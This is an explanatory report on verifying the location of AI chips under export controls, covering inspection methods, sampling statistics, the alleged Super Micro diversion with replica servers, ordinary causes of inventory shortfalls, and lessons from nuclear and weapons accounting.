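Visits take a lot of labour and disrupt the company, so the two researchers would keep them for high-risk exports and for cases where cheaper checks have found an anomaly. Baker is more optimistic about the cost of inspections under a treaty. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, or less, if the rules covered only AI development that needs a lot of computing power.

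Baker makes a similar argument about secrecy. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear-weapon bases. A data centre's address is hardly more sensitive. However, the nuclear powers accepted inspections because they cared a great deal about the weapons, and Baker concedes that states will probably accept less for AI, at least while they treat its security risks as a low priority. Export checks also depend on the country where the chips are, which may not have signed an agreement that lets American officials in.

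Remote video avoids most of the travel. An auditor could watch a data centre's server rooms continuously through fixed cameras, or hold a live session in which staff show rack labels and serial numbers. The International Atomic Energy Agency already watches nuclear material with fixed cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq put remote-controlled cameras at stands for testing missile engines.

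Someone could replace the live video with AI-generated footage. To guard against this, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor control the encrypted video stream and ask staff to do unscripted things. Each camera would hold a digital certificate proving which device the footage comes from, and would be in view of another camera that would record anyone interfering with it. Laser scanners could also detect movement around the equipment, so a cheat would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

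Suitable cameras are hard to buy. The ones nuclear inspectors use are not sold commercially. The two researchers found an off-the-shelf model with the right kind of certificate, but they could not confirm that it records location and time. The practical details of remote inspection therefore still need work, though most of the components exist.

In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor decides where to go. The auditor may ask the employee to open a certain server or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. This suits sites where no one can install fixed cameras, but the method is slow and the auditor sees only what is in front of the lens. At two minutes a chip, a two-hour session covers 60 chips. Even if the video is genuine, checking that many gives only about a 45% chance of detection when 1% of the site's chips are missing.

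### Asking for the chip itself

In a return request, BIS would choose serial numbers at random from a central registry and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would compare each chip with the records and send it back. No one uses this method for export controls yet.

The short deadline makes the request informative, because an owner who has sold the chip to someone in a prohibited country will struggle to get it back in time. Avellar and Grunewald would also require an established courier, to reduce the risk that the owner sends the chip from somewhere else. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the request went out, though not necessarily in the right building.

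Return requests would require data centres to pull chips out of working servers, but the two researchers say operators already do this. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of hardware and memory failures. The researchers conclude that return requests would add only a small fraction to this work, and suggest that BIS could lend owners spare chips in the meantime.

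That depends on how many chips BIS asks for. At a site with 50,000 accelerators, an annual replacement rate of 0.45% means about 225 replacements a year. A 297-chip sample would more than double the number of chips handled. If BIS asked for only 20 chips a year, the extra work would be small, but the chance of detecting a 1% loss at the site would be about 18%.

Return requests look much better when BIS spreads them over a whole country, or when it suspects that a buyer has diverted most of its chips. In a country with 500,000 registered chips, a sample of 298 gives a 95% chance of detecting a 1% loss, and each data centre would have to send only a few. A shell company that has sold all its chips would fail the first request. If it had sold half of them, five requests would catch it about 97% of the time. The method's high rating seems fair for detecting a buyer that has diverted most of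 its chips, but too generous for detecting small losses at one large site.

The work would be unfamiliar to embassies, which would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a chip that carries another chip's number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Couriers lose parcels and owners miss deadlines, so under the proposal a failed request would not be proof of diversion but a reason to investigate or visit.

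### Counts that balance although chips are gone

These methods all rely at some point on matching equipment to a serial number, and someone can put a genuine number on the wrong equipment. In December 2024 the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that some buyers in Southeast Asia had copied the serial numbers of their Nvidia servers and attached them to other machines before inspectors came.

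The Super Micro indictment, which a New York court unsealed on 19 March 2026, describes something similar on a far larger scale. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the server maker and was then a senior executive and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three men charged directed a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to buy about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, ostensibly for itself. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 then had many of the servers repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China without a licence, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May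 2025.

Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. The US Department of Justice alleges that Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection and transferred labels and serial-number stickers to them. The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this to December 2025 and reports that the indictment accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection.

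If this is true, even an inspector who checked labels against a list would have noticed nothing wrong, because each missing machine had a replacement of the right shape with the right number.

The indictment also describes pressure on the manufacturer's compliance team, which held up shipments and started audits as Company-1 bought more. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the allegations that Liaw and Chang worked to lift those holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, one of the audits had begun in late 2024, well before the largest alleged shipments.

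Super Micro had also looked at its exports that year, after its outside auditor resigned. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get round export controls or had known of any diversion. The dates in the court records suggest that the alleged scheme was already under way by then. Even a careful review of 11 transactions can rule out little. If 5% of the company's export transactions had been diversions, a random sample of 11 would have included at least one only about 43% of the time, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise it.

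The three men's cases are at different stages. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says that he pleaded under an agreement with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, and that Chang was still a fugitive. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. The lawyer argued that the company's response could produce documents that matter to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

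Super Micro is not a defendant. On the day the court unsealed the charges, the company said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). Gerut reports that an investigation led by the company's independent directors ended in August 2026 and found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. The company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies but published few details. In mid-November, The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* reported that prosecutors were also examining whether entities linked to Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed, had helped smuggle the company's products. Super Micro says that Megaspeed was never its customer.

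Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the staging happened, since the staging is central to what prosecutors accuse him of. The plea does not prove what Liaw knew or did, and a jury has yet to hear the evidence. For inventory checks, though, whether the staging happened matters more than who was responsible, because inspectors need to know whether someone can show them convincing replicas.

Some of the evidence was surveillance footage of Sun and the broker preparing the replicas, according to the US Department of Justice. An inspector who arrives afterwards sees only the result. This is a good argument for using continuous cameras alongside visits, even though Avellar and Grunewald rate video as less effective than visits.

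After the indictment, they advised inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet against the names submitted in advance, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should also examine labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. A non-working replica should fail that test, but warehouse equipment is often still boxed. The strongest confirmation would be attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key.

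### How substitutes weaken a sample

The earlier calculations assumed that an inspector who selects a missing chip will notice that it is missing. This is reasonable if the space in the rack is empty. If a substitute is there, the inspector has to select it and then also recognise it as false. Let p be the probability of recognising a substitute once the inspector examines it. For a sample that is small compared with the site, the detection probability becomes approximately

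**1 − (1 − p × d/N)ⁿ**

In the example with 50,000 chips, suppose that 500 are substitutes and the inspector examines 297:

| Substitutes that the check exposes | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| All of them | 95% |
| One in two | 77% |
| One in ten | 26% |
| One in a hundred | 3% |
| None | 0% |

If a check exposes only one substitute in ten, each draw has a 1% chance of picking a substitute and a 10% chance of then exposing it, or 0.1% overall. The sample is then no more likely to reveal a problem than if only 50 chips were missing and every absence were obvious. To restore a 95% chance of detection, the inspector would have to examine about 3,000 chips. A better check would reduce that number, to 297 if it exposed every substitute.

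This calculation assumes that the inspector's chance of recognising one replica doesn't depend on whether he recognised the others. That may be too optimistic if the replicas come from a single source. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that he knows how to recognise this kind of replica, in which case he recognises every one he examines, and a 90% chance that he doesn't, in which case he recognises none. The 297-chip sample has a 95% chance of including at least one replica, so the detection probability is 10% of 95%, or 9.5%. Examining more chips barely helps, because even a full census would have only a 10% chance of detecting the replicas.

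A report that no chips are missing must therefore say how they were checked. "297 chips, none missing" is strong evidence if the inspector confirmed that each chip was genuine and working, but weak evidence if he only read the stickers. A second inspection loses most of its value if it uses the same method as the first, because a replica that passed one sticker check will probably pass the next.

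Inspectors will see a shortfall only if a diverter leaves fewer objects in place than the inventory lists. An opportunistic thief may well do that, but a diverter who expects an inspection has a reason to put substitutes in place of the missing chips, and the more chips he has taken, the stronger that reason is. If prosecutors are right about Super Micro's servers, hardware worth more than half a billion dollars left for China in about three weeks, and a count of the labels in the warehouse could still have matched the inventory records.

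## Ordinary reasons why chips go missing from the count

A count can fall short even when nobody has diverted a chip. A missing chip may be on a truck, in a storeroom or on a repair bench, or it may never have existed because a clerk entered the same delivery twice. If one of these explanations is true, there should be a document to support it, and usually an object that an inspector can see.

| Explanation | Document that should exist | What an inspector could see |
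|---|---|---|
| In transit | Waybill or bill of lading, carrier tracking, later a receiving report | The chip when it arrives |
| In a warehouse | Warehouse receipt, storage invoices | The boxed chip |
| At a repair centre | Repair order with the serial number, shipping record | The chip at the depot, or its replacement |
| Scrapped | Destruction certificate, write-off in the accounts | The remains, or footage of the destruction |
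| Moved to another site | Transfer note from both sites | The chip at the other site |
| Sold or leased | Contract, invoice, payment, and a licence if the law requires one | The chip at the customer's site |
| Recorded twice | Two entries for one serial number or one delivery | One chip where the register lists two |
| Stolen | Police report, insurance claim, list of serial numbers | Often nothing |

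Documents from outside the company, such as a depot's repair order or a customer's payment, are the most useful because they are harder to fake. A document should also be older than the count and list serial numbers, since a repair order for "eight GPUs" could explain any eight missing chips.

Leased chips still belong to the company that leases them out, so they may stay on its register while they run in someone else's building. If the manufacturer keeps a chip sent for repair and returns a different one, the total is still right, but the old serial number is missing from the count and the new one isn't on the register.

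### How many chips fail for good

The replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald use comes from Delta, a system at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied its 448 A100s over 895 days and its 608 newer H100s over 146 days. During those periods, staff replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s with memory faults that the chips could not repair themselves. That is six replacements in about 1,340 chip-years of service, or 0.45% a year.

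At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year, but six replacements are very few to extrapolate from. If the failures were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.16% to 0.97%, or 160 to 970 chips a year. Delta's chips were also busy only about half the time, so a company that trains models around the clock may wear its chips out faster.

Other large clusters report much higher figures, because their operators count faults. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give rates for two sizes of training job at Meta. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 B200s, a more recent Nvidia model, and cites Meta's earlier figures for training Llama 3. Here are all of these as yearly rates:

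| Cluster | What the operators counted | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, 1,056 chips | Chips replaced | 0.45 |
| Delta, 1,056 chips | Critical errors | about 1,250 |
| Meta, about 32,000 chips | Interruptions to training | about 10, if each server holds eight chips |
| Meta, up to 16,384 chips (Llama 3) | Unexpected interruptions to training | at least 17 |
| Lablup's report, 504 chips | Failure events | about 22 |
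| Meta, about 100,000 chips | Failures, one every 18 minutes | about 29 |

Operators clear most faults without touching the hardware. Delta's logs contain 16,642 critical errors, or about 2,800 for every chip that staff replaced. Of the 17 failures in Lablup's cluster over 55 days, ten had an error code from the chip's driver, and the standard remedy for all ten was to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server. One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. Other interruptions came from software bugs, network cables and server maintenance. A company that attributes thousands of missing chips to its "failure rate" may therefore be quoting a correct rate for faults that rarely lead to a chip being removed.

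Faults can make chips disappear from an electronic count. One memory error on Delta put a server out of service for 19 hours, and on average its servers were available 99.3% to 99.4% of the time. At that rate, an auditor's software that polls every machine might get no response from some 600 to 700 chips in a fleet of 100,000, even though they are in their racks. Operators also keep machines they distrust out of training jobs, so a list of the servers in a job is a poor substitute for a count. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes excluding machines that had failed before.

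Repairs do take hardware out of the building for a while. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. The number of chips away at any moment depends on how long each repair takes:

**chips away = chips sent away per day × average days away**

Suppose a company has 12,500 servers with eight chips each, 5% of the servers fail every month, and half of those go to the vendor for two weeks. About ten servers leave each day, so roughly 150 servers, with 1,200 chips, are away at any time. If the company instead sends only the 450 chips a year that fail for good, each for four weeks, about 35 chips are away at any time. Much of the difference comes from whether the company sends whole servers or single chips, which its repair orders should show.

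### Errors in the register

DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 inventory records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. Each record gives the quantity of one product in one store, so a record of 12 tins is wrong whether the shelf holds 11 or 13. The study therefore doesn't imply that 65% of the goods were missing.

A data centre should keep much more accurate inventory records than a shop, because it handles far fewer items, each has a serial number, and it doesn't sell them at a till. Some causes of retail errors, such as the promotions and perishable food examined in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Rogelio and colleagues, 2026), hardly apply to a data centre.

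Supply Chain Management Review describes a large electronics retailer where 25% of the product records for a new store were wrong before it opened, probably because of errors at the distribution centre. A new data centre's register could also be wrong from the start if staff copy the supplier's delivery list into it without opening the boxes.

The head of asset tracking at V-Track, which sells asset-tracking services, told Goldstuck in *Lost tech is hiding in plain sight* that first comparisons of records with office computers had revealed discrepancies of up to 20% where nobody had checked regularly. She said most such devices still exist but are in storage, in another office or assigned to the wrong person. The 20% is V-Track's claim about its worst cases, and the company benefits if customers believe it. Employees also take laptops home, but not servers. A company that cited the figure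 to explain 20,000 missing accelerators out of 100,000 would be admitting that its register was nearly useless.

### Theft by ordinary criminals

On 29 August 2026, a truck picked up six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland, California, bound for Fort Worth, Texas. Police lost track of it in San Bernardino County, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$11.4 million in Nvidia cargo reportedly stolen in Oakland heist* (2026). The truck was passed off as a food company's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*. By 9 November, police had not announced any arrests, identified the hardware or confirmed its value, the conservative news site RedState reported in *$11.4 Million in Nvidia Hardware Is Missing* (2026).

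Olaf Groth, a Berkeley business professor, warned that the chips could be going to China, but he was speculating. The resale profit gave an ordinary gang enough reason to steal them. Groth said a chip costing about $550,000 in the United States can sell for $1 million or more abroad. The $550,000 figure fits an eight-chip server much better than a single accelerator. If the pallets held such servers, $11.4 million would buy about 165 chips at that price, or about 325 at the $281,000 per server in the Earthmade indictment.

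In another case, prosecutors charged an alleged gang of six Southern California men over thefts worth as much as $22 million. SFist's *Alleged SoCal Tech Burglar Crew Charged With Stealing $22 Million* (2025) reports that the thefts allegedly included $100,000 of Apple watches and $7 million of Nvidia chips, which were taken from a warehouse the day before they were due at a Supermicro facility. If the gang stole both watches and chips, it was probably taking whatever it could sell.

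Cargo thieves stole about $725 million of goods of all kinds in 3,594 incidents in 2025, according to figures from the analytics firm Verisk CargoNet cited in *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026). In CargoNet's most recent quarter, incidents fell by 26% from a year earlier while the value of the stolen goods more than doubled, according to TechSpot.

News reports of thefts are a poor guide to how many accelerators went missing. Frankel (2026) reported the theft of a trailer with 40 "AI server racks" and 108,230 memory modules, together worth $31 million. Forty full racks of 72 chips each would hold 2,880 accelerators, worth about $86 million at $30,000 each, so the stolen racks were almost certainly not full. Two trailers stolen in Fremont, California, in September 2026, one with Nvidia branding, contained sand, according to RedState. An auditor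 should therefore ask for the packing list before subtracting stolen chips from a shortfall.

The owner should also have given police the serial numbers, because they can lead to a recovery. After two pallets of Nvidia gaming cards vanished from a São Paulo airport, one card turned up on a Brazilian marketplace, and the serial number in its photographs linked it to the missing shipment. Police heard about the Oakland theft 15 days after the pickup, so some delay in reporting is normal, but a theft that a company reports only after an auditor announces a visit deserves more suspicion.

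Stolen chips may be diverted even if the owner had no part in the theft. Witkowski (2025) reports in *LAPD recovers nearly $4 million in stolen freight* that in April 2025 Los Angeles police found $2.7 million of stolen bitcoin-mining computers at the airport, about to leave for Hong Kong. An executive at Overhaul, a supply-chain security firm, told Rogelberg that AI cargo thieves belong to rings that smuggle to China, Russia and Iran. Overhaul sells protection against these thefts, and Rogelberg does not report how many chips are smuggled this way. A police report can explain why an owner no longer has a chip, but it doesn't establish where the chip is.

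### A loss budget for 100,000 chips

An auditor can estimate in advance how many chips could plausibly be missing from the count for each ordinary reason. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators on its register, last counted them all a year ago, and receives 20,000 new ones a year. The first count covers only the racks.

| Cause | Recorded chips absent | Basis for the range | How long the gap should last |
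|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapped but still on the register | 0–970 | Delta's replacement rate | Until staff correct the register |
| At a repair centre | 35–1,200 | IBM's failure rates, assumed repair times | Weeks |
| In transit | 0–2,000 | Assumption: large batches, about 19 days on the way | Weeks |
| In storage, including spares | 0–5,000 | Spare capacity of about 5% | Until inspectors open the storeroom |
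| Moved between sites | 0–1,000 | Assumption: up to 1% | Until the sites compare lists |
| Sold or leased | 0–1,000 | Assumption: up to 1% | Until staff find the contract |
| Recorded twice | 0–1,000 | Assumption: up to 1% | Until staff correct the register |
| Stolen | 0–330 | One theft of Oakland's size | Usually permanent |

The storage row is the largest because operators need spares. Cui and colleagues estimate that a system like Delta would need 5% extra capacity to keep jobs running 99.9% of the time, and Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers as spares. Inspectors who never enter the locked room where a company keeps its spares could miss 5,000 chips that nobody has hidden. Chips can also wait in a warehouse for power or a finished building, which matters in the Megaspeed case.

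The upper limits add up to 12,500 chips, but an auditor shouldn't treat a shortfall as routine just because it is below that total. A company would have to do badly on every row at once to reach it, and someone could hide a very large diversion beneath it. The budget is more useful when checked row by row. For example, if a company says it scrapped 3,500 failed chips during the year, the figure is more than three times the top of the range for scrapped chips, and the company should have certificates for all 3,500.

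Suppose instead that inspectors find 96,500 chips, and the company says that 2,000 of the missing 3,500 are in storage, 800 in transit, 250 out for repair and 450 scrapped. Every figure is within its range. The inspectors then open the storeroom and find 1,900. All 800 chips in transit arrive within three weeks, the repair depot confirms 240, and destruction certificates cover 430. That accounts for 3,370 chips and leaves 130 unexplained.

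Those 130 chips are only 0.13% of the fleet, but they would fill about 16 servers, worth some $4.6 million at the Earthmade price. The auditor can't tell from the number alone whether the chips are missing for a routine reason, such as lost paperwork, and should also look at which chips are missing and for how long.

If the 130 missing chips are a mixture of old and new models from many servers, missing certificates and typing errors are plausible explanations. If almost all come from 16 complete servers of the newest model, breakdowns are a poor explanation, because all eight chips in a server seldom fail together. Someone may have taken those servers for their higher resale value, but that would motivate an ordinary thief as well as a smuggler. One bad delivery record could also produce the pattern.

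Ordinary errors cluster by product. DeHoratius and Raman found that differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in record errors, compared with 2.7% for differences between stores. An auditor who treated every cluster of missing chips in one model as a sign of smuggling would accuse some honest companies.

The auditor also has to ask how many separate events caused the losses. Suppose 40% of the fleet is the newest model and all the missing chips are of that model. If they disappeared in 16 separate incidents that struck servers at random, the chance that all of them would be the newest model is less than one in a million. If they were all in one mixed-up delivery of a single model, the chance is 40%.

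Waiting helps rule out some explanations. Chips in transit should arrive within weeks, and most repairs should end within a few months. Inspectors should compare serial numbers as well as totals at each count. A company might have 250 chips under repair at every count, which is normal if they are different chips each time. If the same 250 are still listed as under repair a year later, the depot has either lost them or never had them.

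The company's scrapping records can further narrow the estimate of ordinary losses. If it has scrapped about 450 chips a year for several years, chance alone would typically change that by only about 20, so 600 in one year would be surprising. A faulty batch could explain the increase, but the manufacturer should then have a run of warranty claims for the same model.

A shortfall can also grow without any diversion if staff never record scrapped chips. At 450 scrapped chips a year, the shortfall would reach 1,350 after three years. The auditor can test this by checking whether the missing chips' serial numbers appear in old fault logs. Chips that stopped reporting after months of memory errors probably failed, but those that worked normally until they disappeared need another explanation.

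## What past shortfalls of weapons and nuclear material turned out to be

An auditor who can't account for 130 chips would want to know how such cases usually turn out. Accelerator audits are too recent to provide much evidence, but governments and inspectors have spent decades looking for missing plutonium, uranium, chemical weapons and missiles.

### How inspectors test a gap in nuclear material

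The formula for material unaccounted for (MUF), as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives it, is

**MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE**

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, so the subtraction is the same as for chips. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, however, all four terms are measurements. If their errors are independent, the standard error of MUF is

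**σ(MUF) = √(σ²(PB) + σ²(X) + σ²(Y) + σ²(PE))**

This is the typical size of the gap that measurement error would produce if nothing had gone. Suppose a plant reports these figures for a year:

| Term | Plutonium | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | 200 kg | 1 kg |
| Increases | 1,000 kg | 3 kg |
| Decreases | 990 kg | 3 kg |
| Ending inventory | 204 kg | 1 kg |

The book inventory is 210 kg, so MUF is 6 kg. Its standard error is √(1 + 9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.5 kg.

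IAEA inspectors then have to judge whether 6 kg is too large to be measurement error. They can set an alarm threshold in advance. If they set it at 1.65 standard errors, which is 7.4 kg here, a plant with no missing material will exceed it in about 5% of periods. The 6 kg shortfall is below the threshold, so there is no alarm. A plant with no missing material would show an apparent loss of 6 kg or more about 9% of the time.

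Plutonium can be missing without raising an alarm. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount someone would need for a first bomb. If a thief took 8 kg from this plant, the test would raise an alarm only about 56% of the time. The loss would have to reach about 15 kg for a 95% chance of an alarm, and that threshold rises with the size of the plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and the standard error of its balance is 1% of that, the loss would have to reach about 264 kg for the same chance.

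Small biases cause trouble over longer periods because they accumulate, while random errors partly cancel. After ten such years, random errors alone would give the cumulative MUF a standard error of about 13.5 kg, only three times the figure for one year. But if the instrument that measures incoming plutonium reads 0.3% too high, the books gain 3 kg a year that never existed, and after ten years the plant appears to have lost 30 kg, which would set off the alarm. A bias in the other direction would hide the theft of 3 kg every year. Inspectors can include the possible bias in the standard error, but this raises it to about 33 kg and the alarm threshold to 54 kg.

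An operator could also falsify the measurements so that MUF is zero. The IAEA therefore measures some of the material itself and compares its results with the operator's.

Under its standard safeguards agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency reports the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) in each area and how accurate that figure is. It does not have to determine who was responsible for a diversion or what the material was for.

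### Material that was still in the plant

At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the shortfall had reached about 70 kg by 1994, almost nine times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kg. The operator said powder had stuck inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. By late 1996 it had cleaned and dismantled equipment, recovered much of the powder, and reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kg. Recovering the missing material is about the strongest evidence an operator can give for an innocent explanation.

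A second shortfall at Tokai was harder to explain. In January 2003 Japan reported that the reprocessing plant there, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, had yielded 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, or about 3% of the total. Officials later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to fragments of fuel casing and 29 kg to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Part of the problem was that the expected figure came partly from calculations of how much plutonium the used fuel should contain. The remaining 59 kg is less than 1% of the plant's output and could easily be measurement error, but it is also enough for seven bombs, and the plant's accounts can't rule out that someone took it.

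In spring 2005, accounting data for the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in north-west England, correctly indicated that material had left the process. A camera inspection that April found that about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell. The liquid contained roughly 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium.

No one had stolen anything, and the operator later pumped the liquid back. But the leak may have begun as early as the summer of 2004, and samples from the cell's drain had contained uranium months before anyone acted on them. The shortfall in the accounts was real, but it was noticed too late to stop a thief who had the same head start.

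### A loss still in dispute, and one that inspectors resolved

In 1965 the US Atomic Energy Commission examined the records of NUMEC, a nuclear fuel company in Apollo, Pennsylvania. It found that the company had lost about 178 kg of highly enriched uranium since 1957. Known process losses accounted for about 84 kg, leaving about 94 kg unexplained. Some CIA officials came to believe that the uranium had gone to Israel's weapons programme. NUMEC's founder, Zalman Shapiro, denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged him.

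When workers later took the plant apart, they found more uranium in its equipment and floors, which supports the innocent explanation for at least part of the gap. The rest remains in dispute, partly because the company's measurements and records were too poor to show how much uranium should have been there. Nobody looked closely until the plant had been producing for eight years, and no later count could recreate the missing records.

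South Africa's uranium records covered an even longer period, but inspectors had far more evidence. After the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, the IAEA had to check that South Africa had declared all its nuclear material. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs.

Inspectors used years of operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the country's pilot plant could have produced. Their first balance showed an apparent discrepancy. Better estimates of the uranium left in waste and in the plant's depleted output largely explained it, and the IAEA concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made.

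Hans Blix, who then led the United Nations inspectors in Iraq, attributed the world's confidence that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons to its "wholehearted cooperation over two years" with inspectors (Blix 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*). A South African delegation had just been in Baghdad to explain how their country had earned that confidence.

### Iraq's missing weapons

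After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear-weapons programme and missiles with a range of more than 150 km. Iraq surrendered some of these to inspectors but said it had destroyed others on its own in the summer of 1991. Inspectors therefore had to draw up a balance, starting with what Iraq had made or imported and subtracting what it had used in war or destroyed.

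The largest gap that Blix mentioned in February 2003 was about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The figure came from an Iraqi air force document, not a physical inspection. The document indicated that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Unless the document was wrong or Iraq had destroyed those bombs, they still existed. There were similar questions about anthrax, the nerve agent VX and long-range missiles.

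By then the inspectors had been working for 11 weeks. They had carried out more than 400 inspections without notice at more than 300 sites, and taken over 200 chemical and 100 biological samples. The three-quarters they had screened were consistent with Iraq's declarations. The only banned weapons they had found were a small number of empty chemical munitions.

Blix told the Security Council that it "must not jump to the conclusion" that the 1,000 tonnes existed, but he did not rule it out. He said a major reason chemicals remained unaccounted for was the lack of adequate evidence that Iraq had destroyed them. Iraq had suggested technical tests to establish how much anthrax and VX ingredients it had poured away, but his experts doubted that anyone could measure this years later and still needed documents and witnesses. Two days before the briefing, Iraq had sent a list of 83 people who it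 said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons.

It was reasonable to argue for a harder line, because Iraq had a record of concealment and the Security Council had required it to account for its weapons. Blix agreed that it was Iraq's job to find the evidence. But a government can fail to account for its weapons without having any left, so evidence that was enough for the Council to find Iraq in breach couldn't establish that 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were in storage.

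Intelligence didn't settle the question. The US Secretary of State had shown the Council satellite images of a munitions depot, and analysts took them as evidence that Iraq was clearing the depot before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the two images were taken several weeks apart and said the movement "could just as easily have been a routine activity".

The inspectors did establish some violations by examining equipment. Missile experts agreed that both versions of Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 km. Iraq had also imported 380 missile engines in breach of the UN rules. It had declared both the missiles and the engines, so neither finding depended on the list of missing items.

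The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. When Blix gave his final report in June, inspectors had still found no evidence of resumed weapons programmes or significant quantities of banned items, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). The Los Angeles Times' *Blix’s Final Words to Security Council on Iraq Are of Caution* (2003) reported that he repeated that nobody should assume something exists "just because it is unaccounted for". He also suggested that the inspectors' presence could have contained the threat until they had an answer, according to the same article.

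The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team with full access to the country, published its main report in autumn 2004. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed. Iraq's nuclear-weapons programme had also ended in 1991. But the group thought that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended.

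Most of Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons had been destroyed without documentation, but some had been forgotten or abandoned. Between 2004 and 2011, American troops found about 5,000 old chemical munitions there, many of them corroded. These dated from before 1991 and weren't the active arsenal that governments had described before the war.

The IAEA made the opposite mistake in Iraq before 1991. The declared material was in place, but the agency failed to detect a secret nuclear programme in which Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb elsewhere. Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, recalled that information from a government led inspectors to important parts of the programme in 1991.

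A stricter inspection system followed, and Baker found no known major failure of its strongest version. However, the system's record is based on very few known attempts to cheat, and undiscovered attempts would not appear in it.

### Weapons sent to Ukraine

The United States tracks some sensitive military equipment by serial number after giving it to other countries. The tracked equipment sent to Ukraine includes Javelin and Stinger missiles, Switchblade drones and night-vision devices. By 2 June 2023, Ukraine had received $1.699 billion of this equipment, and inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of it, or 59%, according to the US Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024).

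The watchdog described the billion dollars of weapons as "delinquent". The database marks an item as delinquent if nobody has inventoried it within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of its last inventory, so the total can include missiles that are still in the right depot.

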